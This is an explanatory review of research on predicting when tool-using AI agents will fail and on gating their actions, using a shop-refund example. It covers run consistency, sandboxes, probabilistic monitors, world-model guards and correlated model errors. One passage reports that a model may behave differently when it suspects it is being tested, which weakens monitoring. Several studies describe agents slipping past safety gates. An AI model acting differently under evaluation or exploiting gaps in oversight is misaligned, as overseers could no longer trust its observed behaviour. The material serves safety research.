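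This doesn't show that variation predicts failure, because the classifiers are trained on labelled examples to recognise which actions are bad signs, while a consistency measure only detects that the runs differ. The labels make the prediction much stronger but are hard to get for a new request. Gill and colleagues reduced the number needed by training a model on many tasks, so that it could make predictions for a new task from a few successful and failed runs. With two of each, it matched or beat the best simple classifier trained on eight of each. It also worked for agents built on models that weren't in its training data, but on an unfamiliar benchmark it did no better than an untrained version. A shop would probably need several labelled examples of its own agent's work for each common type of request.

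### Consistent actions don't imply consistent results

The measures so far predict which tasks or runs will fail, but a company choosing between agents wants to know which one behaves most reliably overall. To compare reliability, Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task and measured outcome consistency and trajectory consistency separately.

Their outcome measure considers only success and failure. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, the task scores

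outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

Across five runs, five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. This measure is coarser than comparing outcome classes because it counts two failed runs as consistent even if one refunds the wrong item and the other refunds nothing. It also requires a correct answer for every task, so it can't be used to predict failure on a new one.

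The Princeton project behind the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* compared how often each type of action appeared in two runs, and how many insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn one sequence of actions into the other. The tracker, the project's dashboard, gives results after a correction to the outcome formula, which had originally given zero to every task with mixed results. Across the 15 agents, outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, consistency in the types of action from 0.77 to 0.90, and consistency in their order from 0.58 to 0.78.

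Agents with more consistent actions did not generally have more consistent results. Across the 15 agents, the published scores for action-order consistency and outcome consistency have a correlation of about −0.2, which is close to none for a group that small. The agent with the lowest outcome consistency, 0.55, scored above average on both measures of action consistency. The agent with the least consistent action order had an outcome consistency of 0.80, but this mostly reflected repeated failures, since it solved only 17% of the tasks.

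This is consistent with the finding that action variation helps predict failure on particular tasks. One agent may vary its actions more than another on every task and still vary them most on the tasks it fails. But a variation threshold chosen for one agent may not suit another, so a company that replaces its agent's model would need to retest it.

### The cost of extra runs, and the missing live test

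Three extra runs roughly quadruple the cost of a task. The judge adds only about $0.002 per task in Bouchard and Chauhan's experiment. Mehta estimates that running a question three times costs between $0.03 and $0.15, depending on the model. Ma and colleagues spent about $245 on GPT-5.4-mini for 502 tasks with ten runs each, or roughly 5 cents a run. These sums are small compared with the cost of a wrong refund, but they add up for an agent that handles thousands of routine requests.

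Using fewer runs saves money but predicts failure less accurately. On the τ²-bench tasks, the average AUROC of the trajectory equivalence rate was 0.63 with one extra run and 0.68 with three. For several models, AUROC was still rising at three extra runs, so more might help.

Bouchard and Chauhan also tested a method that needs less computation and carries out no extra actions. At each of 647 points in recorded airline conversations, they sampled gpt-4o-mini's next action five more times and checked whether it was the same. The best version had an AUROC of 0.588, compared with 0.647 for the trajectory equivalence rate with the same model and tasks. There were only 12 successful runs, so this is weak evidence of a real difference. Complete runs are plausibly more informative, though, because a small difference in one action can have large effects later, or none.

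In the experiments, each run had its own copy of the database and its own simulated customer. A more basic problem than cost for a live shop is that a real customer won't have the same conversation four times, so the shop would have to simulate the customer as well as the payment system. The simulated customer would add variation. Bouchard and Chauhan kept theirs at temperature zero, but its replies could still change when the agent said something different, so their scores reflect the agent and customer together.

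Bouchard and Chauhan's main experiment also scored only completed runs, so the reference run had already changed the database by the time the scores were available. They say they measured how well the scores classify runs afterwards, not whether acting on a score during a run would prevent harm. They advise against using any of these scores as a safety gate without testing it on the intended model and tasks.

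Gill and colleagues made predictions during runs and let their model wait when its confidence was below a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, it stopped 45% of customer-service runs early, and its predictions were correct for 84% of those. They used the predictions to save computing time while training an agent, where a wrong prediction only makes the training signal less accurate. A shop's gate would need a correct prediction before a particular call went through, and a run that looks likely to fail overall may still have several harmless lookups left before the refund.

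## Can consequences be predicted before the agent acts?

Scoring completed runs shows how a task tends to end, but a gate has to evaluate a call before the call is executed. It can try the call in a copy of the environment, use past runs to estimate how often the agent goes on to reach a bad state, or use a world model, which predicts how the environment will change after a given action.

### Trying the call in a copy

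A sandbox is a copy of the environment that is isolated from real systems. To check a refund, the shop copies its database, runs the agent's call on the copy and checks what changed. If the result is acceptable, it runs the same call on the live database. Zhao, Liu and colleagues built a check of this kind in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026). In one of their examples, an agent is about to publish a report that still contains personal identifiers. Running the call in the sandbox reveals the disclosure, so the agent can remove the identifiers and submit the new version for another test.

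A dry run reports what a command would do without doing it, so it doesn't need a copy. For example, the "git push" command has an option that lists the updates it would send. Similarly, many databases let a program make several changes, inspect the result and cancel them all before they become permanent.

Both methods use the real software, so they avoid the errors of a model that predicts what the software will do. But they can test only what the shop controls. A copied database doesn't show whether a customer's bank will accept a refund. The shop has to simulate the payment system, and the simulation will decline refunds only if someone has programmed it to. Even with an accurate simulation of Case C, where the payment system declines three refunds in ten, a single test would miss the problem 70% of the time.

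A dry run can also omit the most important consequence. A dry run of "git push" lists the updates but not who can read the receiving repository. The live system can also change after the test, for example if a staff member refunds the order before the agent does.

### Estimating risk from past runs

A shop that can't copy its systems may still have records of what its agent did before. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor, first released as Pro2Guard, that uses such records to calculate the chance that a new run will never reach an unsafe state. Someone who knows the task first chooses a few yes-or-no conditions that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each possible combination of answers is a state, and some states count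 as unsafe. The monitor calculates the chance from how often past runs moved from each state to each other state.

Here is an invented example with three states. In "order unclear", the agent doesn't yet know which order the customer means. In "order settled", it has found out, and the run counts as safe from then on. In "wrong refund", it has refunded the wrong item. Suppose the shop's records contain 100 steps that began in "order unclear". After 60 of them the order was still unclear, after 30 it was settled, and after 10 the agent had issued a wrong refund. Let x be the chance that a run now in "order unclear" avoids a wrong refund. Then

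x = 0.6x + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0

which gives x = 0.3/0.4, or 75%. Only one step in ten leads directly to a wrong refund, but the agent can spend several steps in the unclear state, so the total risk is 25%. If the shop requires at least a 90% chance of staying safe, the monitor intervenes at once. It can stop the agent, alert a person, or add a warning to the agent's prompt.

Wang and colleagues add one to the count of every possible move so that a move missing from the records doesn't get a probability of zero. With 100 recorded steps, this lowers the estimate from 75% to 74%. With ten steps in the same proportions, it lowers the estimate to 67%, which would change the decision of a shop with a 70% threshold.

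The method ignores how the agent reached its current state, so it wouldn't raise the false alarm of Case A, where the agent takes five routes to the same refund. Ignoring this history is also its main weakness. An agent that has failed five times to identify the order may be more likely to guess than one that has just started, but the monitor treats them alike unless the states record the number of attempts. The calculation describes what the agent usually does from a given state, not what one proposed call would do. To judge a particular refund, the shop would have to include the pending call in the state description.

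Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated household agent that used GPT-4o-mini, with 30 recorded runs per task.

| What the monitor did | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stopped the agent if the chance of staying safe fell below 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stopped it below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stopped it below 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stopped it below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
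| Warned it below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest setting prevented most unsafe runs but also most of the work. A warning was a better compromise. It removed about two thirds of the unsafe runs and kept four fifths of the completed tasks, presumably because the agent could often find another way to finish.

The team also tried the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. With a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a violation. At 70%, the earliest warning came almost 39 seconds before a violation, but the monitor also flagged every safe drive.

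They describe the monitor's probabilities as well calibrated. Their evidence is that the predicted risk of a collision rises from 47% to 57% when a vehicle with priority is ahead. That increase is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the predictions match how often collisions happened. Thirty runs is also far too few for a formal guarantee. They calculate that the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to give 95% confidence that the estimated probability is within ten percentage points of the true one.

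### Asking a world model

A world model can predict the result of a call that nobody has tried before. For tool-using agents, the prediction is usually text, such as a description of the next web page or a tool's reply. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these text world models and divides them into three designs: a language model trained on records of states, actions and results; an existing model prompted to describe what would happen; and a program, written by a language model, that simulates the environment.

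A program that predicts consequences gives the same answer every time, and a developer can inspect and test it. It suits systems with fixed rules, such as a refund policy, but each system needs its own program. Prompting a model takes the least work and can draw on general knowledge, but Li, Wang and colleagues warn that prompted models invent details and are poorly calibrated. Training a model gives accurate predictions if there is enough data. In simple text-based household and science simulations, models needed about 20,000 recorded runs to reach their best performance, when they predicted the next state correctly about 99% of the time. In a test with many different tools, predictions were still improving at 160,000 runs.

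Even small errors add up when a model predicts several steps ahead. If each prediction is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all 20 predictions in a chain are right only 82% of the time. Prompted models do worse. They pick the correct next state in more than 75% of cases, but they rarely score above 65% on planning whole procedures.

A prediction can also be accurate overall but wrong about the detail that matters. The survey describes predicted shopping pages that closely match the real page in wording and meaning but omit the product the agent was looking for. Similarly, predicting "order 1042 refunded" instead of "order 1041 refunded" gets only one digit wrong, but that error makes the prediction useless for deciding whether to approve the refund.

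### How SafePred uses its predictions

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applies a prompted world model to agents that operate a computer. In the paper's example, an agent has to get a software project running and changes the computer's main version of Python, the programming language the project uses. The project now runs, so the change looks harmless. But other programs that depended on the old version stop working, and the user may have to reinstall the whole system. Installing the new version in a separate environment for the project would also have got it running, without the damage.

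SafePred checks each proposed action as follows.

1. **Inputs.** The world model receives a description of the screen, the proposed action, the user's task, the safety policies, up to seven recent steps and the agent's current plan.
2. **Short-term prediction.** It describes what will change on the screen immediately after the action.
3. **Long-term prediction.** It describes how the action will affect the rest of the task, such as whether it creates an obstacle that nobody can undo. It doesn't simulate every later step, because Chen and colleagues consider long simulations unreliable.
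4. **Policy check.** It lists the policies that the predicted results would break and explains why. A fixed rule turns this list into a risk score.
5. **Threshold.** If the score is no higher than a chosen limit, the action runs.
6. **Replanning.** If the score is too high, the world model explains the danger and suggests alternatives. The agent revises its plan and proposes another action, which goes through the same check.

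In the Python example, the short-term prediction would be that the project runs. Only the long-term prediction could reveal that other programs will fail.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, and WASP, a set of web tasks in which an attacker has planted malicious instructions. GPT-4o was the agent, and a larger Qwen model made the predictions. They compared SafePred with HarmonyGuard, which checks actions against the same kind of policies but doesn't predict the actions' later effects.

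| | OS-Harm: followed policies | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: followed policies | WASP: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 87% | 22% | 55% | 63% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 93% | 76% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 98% | 98% |

SafePred did best on every measure, and unlike ProbGuard, it didn't gain safety by preventing the agent from finishing. Its suggestions seem to have helped the agent with the task itself. Running the agent with SafePred used nearly twice as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as running it with no guard, and took about three times as long. HarmonyGuard took as long as SafePred.

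There is much less evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm. Chen and colleagues list 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, and the unguarded agent followed the policies on 93% of them, breaking a policy on only three. HarmonyGuard did no better, while SafePred prevented all three violations. The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on these tasks as 35%, but this is its rate for all 100 tasks. The other figures imply that it completed 11 of the 44, or 25%, compared with 23% for the unguarded agent. Most of SafePred's measured benefit therefore comes from avoiding immediate dangers, which a guard can often recognise without predicting far ahead.

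### A faster prediction that nobody can read

Asking a large language model about every action is slow. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written prediction with a list of numbers. A small neural network keeps a fixed-size summary of the run so far and predicts how a proposed action will change it. From the predicted summary, it calculates one score for immediate danger and another for risk that has built up over several steps. For example, an agent might find a confidential file, copy it to a shared folder and then create a public link, steps that are harmful only in combination.

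In the reported tests, DreamGuard averaged 25 milliseconds per call, about 424 times faster than SafePred, which took between 7 and 19 seconds. A shop could run DreamGuard before every lookup without the customer noticing a delay. But its prediction is a list of numbers that people can't interpret, so staff who received a warning would see only a score, with no description of what might go wrong.

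On SafetyDrift, a set of runs in which risk builds up gradually, DreamGuard flagged 96% of the unsafe runs and 4% of the safe ones. SafePred flagged 37% of the unsafe runs and 44% of the safe ones, far worse than its own paper would suggest. The comparison favours DreamGuard, because Lin, Yu and colleagues had trained it on other runs from SafetyDrift, while SafePred was built for computer screens. The two papers also measured different things, since Chen and colleagues counted how often the agent stayed within the policies after receiving SafePred's advice, while the later tests counted how many recorded runs SafePred flagged.

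The results also show how a threshold can fail in a new setting. Lin, Yu and colleagues took the highest score from each of a collection of safe runs and set the thresholds so that only a small share of these runs would exceed them. This controls the rate of false alarms as long as new runs resemble the old ones. DreamGuard flagged 10%, 14% and 29% of the safe runs on three other sets of tasks with the same thresholds.

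Predicting the next state helped. On one of these sets, a version that scored only the current state flagged 25% of safe runs, compared with 10% for the full system, and caught slightly fewer unsafe runs.

### One predicted consequence is not a distribution

SafePred produces one description of what will happen, but measuring outcome entropy requires the probability of each possible result. Its risk score reflects which policies the described outcome would break, not the probability of breaking them. In Case C, a world model might predict the most likely result, that the refund will go through, and leave out the 30% chance that the payment system declines it.

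A simple way to estimate these probabilities is to sample several predictions from the world model and count how often each outcome appears. But these frequencies may not match the payment system's. A model trained mostly on text about successful refunds may predict success ten times out of ten, even if some refunds fail.

Even with a perfect world model, predicting the outcome of only one call would leave out the uncertainty in Case B, so the shop also has to sample the agent's choices. Suppose the agent proposes refunding the kettle in six of ten samples and the coat in the other four, and the world model gives each refund a 70% chance of going through. The predicted probabilities are then 0.42 for a kettle refund, 0.28 for a coat refund, and 0.30 for no refund. The shop can calculate the resulting outcome entropy, 1.56 bits, before issuing any refund.

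Another approach is to compare predictions from several world models. This can separate randomness in the environment from a lack of information about it. For example, one model might give a refund a 90% chance of going through and another 50%. Their average is 70%, which has an entropy of 0.88 bits. The two predictions have entropies of 0.47 and 1 bit, or 0.73 on average. The 0.15-bit difference between this average and the 0.88 bits measures how much the models disagree. More information about the payment system could remove the disagreement, but it wouldn't stop the system from declining refunds at random.

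Models can also agree and be wrong. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) examines this problem in world models for robots, where developers often train several copies that differ only in their random starting point and the order of the training data. It cites earlier work on predictions many steps long, in which the copies agreed more as their predictions drifted further from what happened. The predictions had drifted towards situations common in the training data. Copies also can't disagree about something missing from their input. If the input doesn't include who can read a code repository, every copy may predict that a "git push" is harmless.

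Testing the calibration of such a spread would show whether it is reliable. A tester would collect many proposed calls, have the world model assign probabilities to each call's possible outcomes, and compare these probabilities with what happens when the calls run in a sandbox that includes realistic failures. A literature search found no study that has done this for tool-using agents, although one may exist. In their survey of uncertainty methods, Lin, Lan and colleagues say that calibrated confidence is difficult to obtain when agents use tools. Of the tool-use papers they classified, only two used repeated sampling and one used an ensemble or a similar method.

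*WorldLLM* (2025) measured how often the true next state in a text-based game was among the three that a language model ranked most likely. It always was when the player picked up one object, and never was when the player grew a plant. A version of the model that had inferred some of the game's rules included the true state in its top three for 40% of the plants. The test measures whether the model ranks the right outcome near the top, but not whether its probabilities are correct.

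Chen and colleagues acknowledge that SafePred depends on the accuracy and calibration of its predictions. It will obstruct harmless work if it overestimates risk and allow delayed harm if it underestimates risk.

### Does prediction make agents safer?

SafePred and DreamGuard were tested by their own developers. Zhao and colleagues ran the most thorough independent test of the general approach, separating the effect of the predictions from the effect of the gate. They tested four agents under three conditions. In the first, the agents had no world model. In the second, prediction was optional, so an agent could ask about an action but did not have to follow the prediction. In the third, prediction was binding. The world model checked every eligible action, and if the gate blocked one, the agent had to propose another. The predictions followed SafePred's method, and in the main tests each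 agent's own model also served as its world model.

The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, which tests whether agents stay within the tools, data and information flows they have permission to use. The table gives their scores out of 100 for safety and task completion. The household tasks came from IS-Bench, and the table gives the percentage of runs that completed the task and the percentage that both completed it and passed every safety check. Each cell shows the results with no prediction, optional prediction and binding prediction, in that order.

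| Agent | Digital: safety | Digital: completion | Household: completed | Household: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 77.6 / 77.6 / 77.6 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 96.2 / 96.8 / 92.6 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 98.7 / 96.6 / 94.2 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
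| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 97.5 / 95.0 / 94.0 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

Optional prediction made little consistent difference. Binding prediction raised the safety scores of all four agents on the digital tasks by 2.7 to 10.1 points, though GLM and GPT completed noticeably less. On the household tasks, it helped only Gemini, and the other three agents completed fewer tasks safely than they did with no world model.

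Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Zhao and colleagues measured the Qwen agent without prediction three times on the digital tasks, as a baseline for different world models, and its safety score ranged from 76.8 to 78.8. A gain of 2.7 points isn't much larger than that 2-point range, but gains of 8 or 10 points are. Binding prediction still improved the Qwen agent's safety when other models made the predictions, but by only about 3 or 4 points.

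With binding prediction, the average run on the digital tasks used about 850,000 tokens, 6.3 times as many as without prediction. On the household tasks, it used 3.2 times as many. Most of the extra tokens came from repeated checks, repeated copies of the run's history and policies, and new proposals from the agent after the gate blocked an action.

### Missed risks further ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately, using recorded runs. They gave seven models the history of a run and a proposed action, and asked whether that action would break a safety rule. They asked the same question about each of the next five actions on the digital tasks and each of the next two on the household tasks.

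Many of the models were accurate overall but missed a large share of the risky actions. This can happen because most actions are safe. If five actions in a hundred are risky, a model that calls every action safe is 95% accurate but catches none of the risky ones. Several models caught far fewer risks after the first step, even when their overall accuracy hardly changed. They also became worse at naming the rule that the agent would break. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, continued to catch risks at a fairly steady rate when it judged a later step directly.

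Predicting a later step is hard partly because the model must also predict the agent's actions in between. A risk five actions ahead depends on four intervening choices and on how the environment responds to them. A gate that checks every action can assess the risky one just before it runs, when the prediction is easier. But an earlier action may already have done the damage by then, as in the Python example.

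In some cases, the models caught more risks when given the full safety rules for a task. With only general advice or rules from other tasks, several models were accurate overall on the household tasks but missed many dangers. A world model for a shop would therefore need the shop's own refund rules, even if it could predict every change to the database.

### Safety gains without useful predictions

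Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents used the content of the predictions by altering it. They removed the explanation, replaced it with irrelevant text or filler, garbled its key words, or reversed the whole prediction so that safe actions looked risky and vice versa. All of these tests used binding prediction on the digital tasks.

| Prediction given to the Qwen agent | Safety | Completion |
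|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of running the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The agent was safest when the prediction was reversed, but it completed almost nothing. Most actions are harmless, so reversing the prediction blocks most of them, and an agent that does very little breaks few rules. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion under the same condition. A safety score alone therefore can't show that a guard predicts well.

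In the test with irrelevant explanations, as in all the others except the reversal, the gate still used the world model's original judgement of whether the action was risky. Only the text that the agent received was useless. Qwen's high safety score therefore shows that a gate can prevent violations without a good explanation, but not that it can do so without a good prediction. The explanation did help the agent finish, as completion fell by more than 10 points without it. For Gemini, removing the explanation, garbling it or making it irrelevant lowered both safety and completion.

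The sandbox tests remove prediction errors by running the action in a copy of the environment and giving the gate the actual result. This was no safer than an ordinary prediction for Qwen and GLM, but it raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 and slightly improved its completion. All three models still committed violations. Each test covered only one action and the safety checks available at that point, so a run could pass every test and still break a rule that the checks didn't cover or that depended on several actions together.

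In one household run, the world model correctly predicted a danger, but the gate still ended up allowing the action. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the first attempt, and the world model's output recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulation didn't support switching it off, so the agent proposed pouring again. The world model predicted the same danger but gave it a risk score of 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, so the gate allowed the pour. The run failed its safety check.

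In another run, an agent queried the world model about a compliance report it was about to file. The world model found no personal data in the report and gave it a risk score of zero. This prediction covered only the report's contents, but the agent treated it as clearance for everything it had done and filed the report. The evaluator recorded a violation because the agent had broken a rule about access to a neighbouring case.

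### Agents that don't use foresight well

When prediction is optional, agents often don't use it. In Zhao and colleagues' digital tasks, agents consulted the world model in 25–47% of runs. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted it, and the other agents did in at most 16% of runs. On the digital tasks, agents changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations, but the recorded rate of replacing an unsafe action with a safe one was 0–20%.

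*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in an experiment where the predictions were exactly right. Nine models that can read images acted as agents in puzzles, navigation tasks and robot tasks. Before each move, the agent could try it in an exact copy of the environment, see the result, and then decide what to do in the real one.

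Letting agents test actions in an exact copy of the environment lowered the average success rate of six models, raised it slightly for two, and left one unchanged. Llama 4 Maverick used the copy in nearly every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in about a fifth of tasks and improved from 47% to 48%. When Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate every action before taking it, average success fell on all four kinds of task.

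The agents often got stuck in loops, simulating and replanning without making progress. Some misread the results or lost track of the goal. Runs with more simulations were less successful, although this may be partly because agents simulated more when a task was already going badly.

These models were from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but Zhao and colleagues saw some of the same behaviour in models from 2026. The experiment also measured success at tasks where a mistake leads to little more than a failed attempt. Foresight that slows an agent down in a puzzle could still be worthwhile before an irreversible payment.

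Qian and colleagues suggest that agents use simulation to compare several options, because an agent that simulates only its preferred action tends to look for confirmation. In Case B, the agent would simulate refunding the kettle and, separately, refunding the coat. Both refunds would succeed in the simulation, so the agent would still have to ask the customer which one to issue.

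## What can agreement among outcomes fail to show?

Suppose the customer in Case B wants a refund for the coat but bought the kettle more recently. If the agent always takes "my order" to mean the latest one, it refunds the kettle in all ten runs. The outcome entropy is zero, even though every run refunds the wrong order.

More runs don't show whether the outcome is right. Repeated sampling estimates how often this agent, given this message, reaches each outcome. If it always picks the latest order, a thousand runs will give the same result as ten. Even 299 identical runs only put an upper bound on the chance that the next run will end differently, not on the chance that it will be wrong.

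### Agreement, correctness and harm

Agreement among outcomes can fail to show whether they are correct or harmful. Correctness depends on what the customer wanted and what the shop's rules allow, and harm depends on the damage an outcome does and whether anyone can undo it. If ten runs all pass a refund request to staff, they agree and harm nobody, but none of them issues the refund. Ten runs can also agree on the right refund and all have a harmful side effect that the outcome description leaves out.

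Runs that agree on an outcome can all be wrong, as the programs in the code experiments sometimes were. Disagreement is stronger evidence, because if only one outcome is right, at least one of the disagreeing runs must be wrong.

### Asking a different model

A second model might read "my order" differently and expose the mistake. This depends on how often the two models make the same errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. The chance that both accept a false claim is

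p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, the figure is 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 brings it down only to 8.2%, whereas keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting each model's error rate to 15% brings it down to 6.8%.

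Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets, using probes, simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

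Larger groups of models can also agree on a wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Using more accurate models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated.

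A second model can still help flag possible errors. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the legal questions, so when the majority was wrong, at least one dissenting model was often right. Different models also disagreed about ambiguous programming tasks twice as often as two samples from the same model. These studies used questions and short programs, so they don't show how often two tool-using agents would refund the same wrong order.

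A tester can also look for contradictions by asking a model separately whether the customer means the kettle and whether the customer means the coat. If only one can be true and the model answers yes to both, it must be wrong about one. Gorbett and colleagues used such pairs to detect shared errors without knowing the right answers. The method revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false claim and consistently rejected the true one, as an agent that always picks the latest order would.

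### Outside checks and past results

An outside check works best when its errors have different causes from the agent's. The shop could ask the customer to confirm "kettle, order 1041" before it pays, or compare the order number with the one on the return label. Each check catches only some errors. A limit on refund amounts would stop a £3,000 refund for a £30 kettle, but not a £30 refund for the kettle when the customer wanted to return the coat.

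The shop can use past results to estimate how often agreed outcomes are right. Suppose it reviews 200 old requests on which all ten trial runs agreed, and finds that 12 ended in the wrong refund. It can then estimate a 94% chance of being right when the runs agree on similar requests. This corrects the gate's estimate on average but doesn't identify which of the next 200 requests will go wrong. The figure may also stop applying when the shop changes its model, its policy or the products it sells.

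Trial runs predict live behaviour only if the agent acts similarly in both, and an agent that suspects a test may not. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties people rely on to monitor AI systems are weakening. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's review of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, but did not estimate how much the model's behaviour changed.

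### Why runs differ

When runs do disagree, the outcome entropy doesn't show why, and different causes need different responses. The table adapts a classification by Lin and colleagues to the shop.

| Cause | Example | How a tester could recognise it | What may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | The customer has two orders and names neither | The runs agree once the request names the order | Ask the customer |
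| The model's own variability | The agent sometimes misremembers the refund policy | The runs still differ when the request is clear and the tools give fixed replies | Give the agent the policy, or refer the case to staff |
| Unpredictable tools or surroundings | The payment system sometimes declines a valid refund | The same call from the same state has different results | Check the payment's status before retrying or informing the customer |

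These causes can occur together. In the earlier example with an outcome entropy of 1.56 bits, the request was unclear and the payment system also declined 30% of refunds. If the customer answers a clarifying question with "the kettle" and the agent follows the answer, the two remaining outcomes have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The entropy falls by 0.68 bits to 0.88 bits. Asking the customer more questions can't reduce it further, because the remaining uncertainty is about whether the payment system will decline the refund.

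A tester can also separate these causes without a real customer. Hou and colleagues' method, as described by Lin and colleagues, is to write several clarified versions of a request and compare the answers. If the answers differ between versions but agree within each one, the request is the likely cause.

### Can an agent tell when a request is unclear?

An agent that reports a single confidence score may give a low one because the request is unclear or because the task is hard. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the agent report two scores instead. Before choosing an action, the agent rates how much the request leaves open, from 0 for a complete request to 1 for one that lacks critical details, and it must ask for clarification if the rating is at least 0.5. It also rates its confidence in the action it proposes.

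Matsnev tested this with five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, and made half of them unclear. A shopping request might omit the product's colour, and a household request might become "put a mug somewhere". When the agent asked about an unclear task, the simulated user gave it the full original request.

The comparison included two simpler methods, in which the agent could also ask questions but reported only one confidence score. One of them kept earlier scores in the agent's history. The study measured performance by F1, which combines the share of questions that were needed with the share of unclear tasks on which the agent asked. The table gives averages over the five models, calculated from the published results. The last row gives the score an agent would get by asking every time.

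| Method | Shopping: F1 | Shopping: right decisions | Household: F1 | Household: right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 32% | 0.39 | 58% |
| One score, kept in the history | 0.21 | 29% | 0.50 | 63% |
| Separate score for the request | 0.46 | 49% | 0.68 | 68% |
| Always asking | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |

The separate score was clearly better than a single one, and on the household tasks it also helped agents distinguish clear requests from unclear ones. On the shopping tasks, however, the agents' decisions about whether to ask were no better on average than always asking. Results varied widely between models. GLM-4.7 made the right decision on 72% of shopping tasks, while GPT-5.1 asked about only one in ten of the unclear ones. On the household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked about nearly half of the unclear requests, and 94% of its questions were needed.

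Assessing the request may distract an agent from the task. Across all the benchmarks, including three without added ambiguity, average task success was 28.6% with one confidence score and 27.0% with the separate request score. That difference could be due to chance, but GPT-5.1's success on a set of realistic website tasks fell from 32% to 19%. Matsnev found that agents sometimes spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on choosing the action.

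The agents were also overconfident in their actions. GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its success rate on every benchmark, with a calibration error between 0.24 and 0.66. Matsnev acknowledges that deleting words from instructions is an artificial way to create ambiguity. The simulated user also supplied every missing detail, however vague the question, whereas real customers may give partial or confused answers.

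### When a tool returns false information

Asking the customer doesn't help if the agent has the right order but the shop's software reports its status wrongly. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in simulated retail conversations from τ²-bench. They replayed each conversation up to an order lookup, then changed the result to an error message, an order with a false but valid status (such as "delivered" instead of "pending"), or an order with a payment method that didn't belong to the customer.

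The researchers then calculated single-step action entropy from the probabilities that the model, Qwen3-8B, gave to its 17 possible next actions (16 tools and a reply to the customer). With the true record, the model usually gave almost all the probability to one action, and its median entropy was below 0.01 bits.

The false status caused the largest increases in entropy, including one of 1.7 bits. But it also made the model almost certain in 8 of the 20 cases where it had been at least slightly unsure. At later steps, the typical difference in entropy from the unaltered conversation was close to zero.

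The model's preferred action could still be different. Over the steps Xu and colleagues measured, the false status changed the most likely action 15 times. Nine of these changes were to a tool that alters the database, and none to a tool that would recheck the order. But after an error message, 16 of 28 changes were to a tool that rereads the records.

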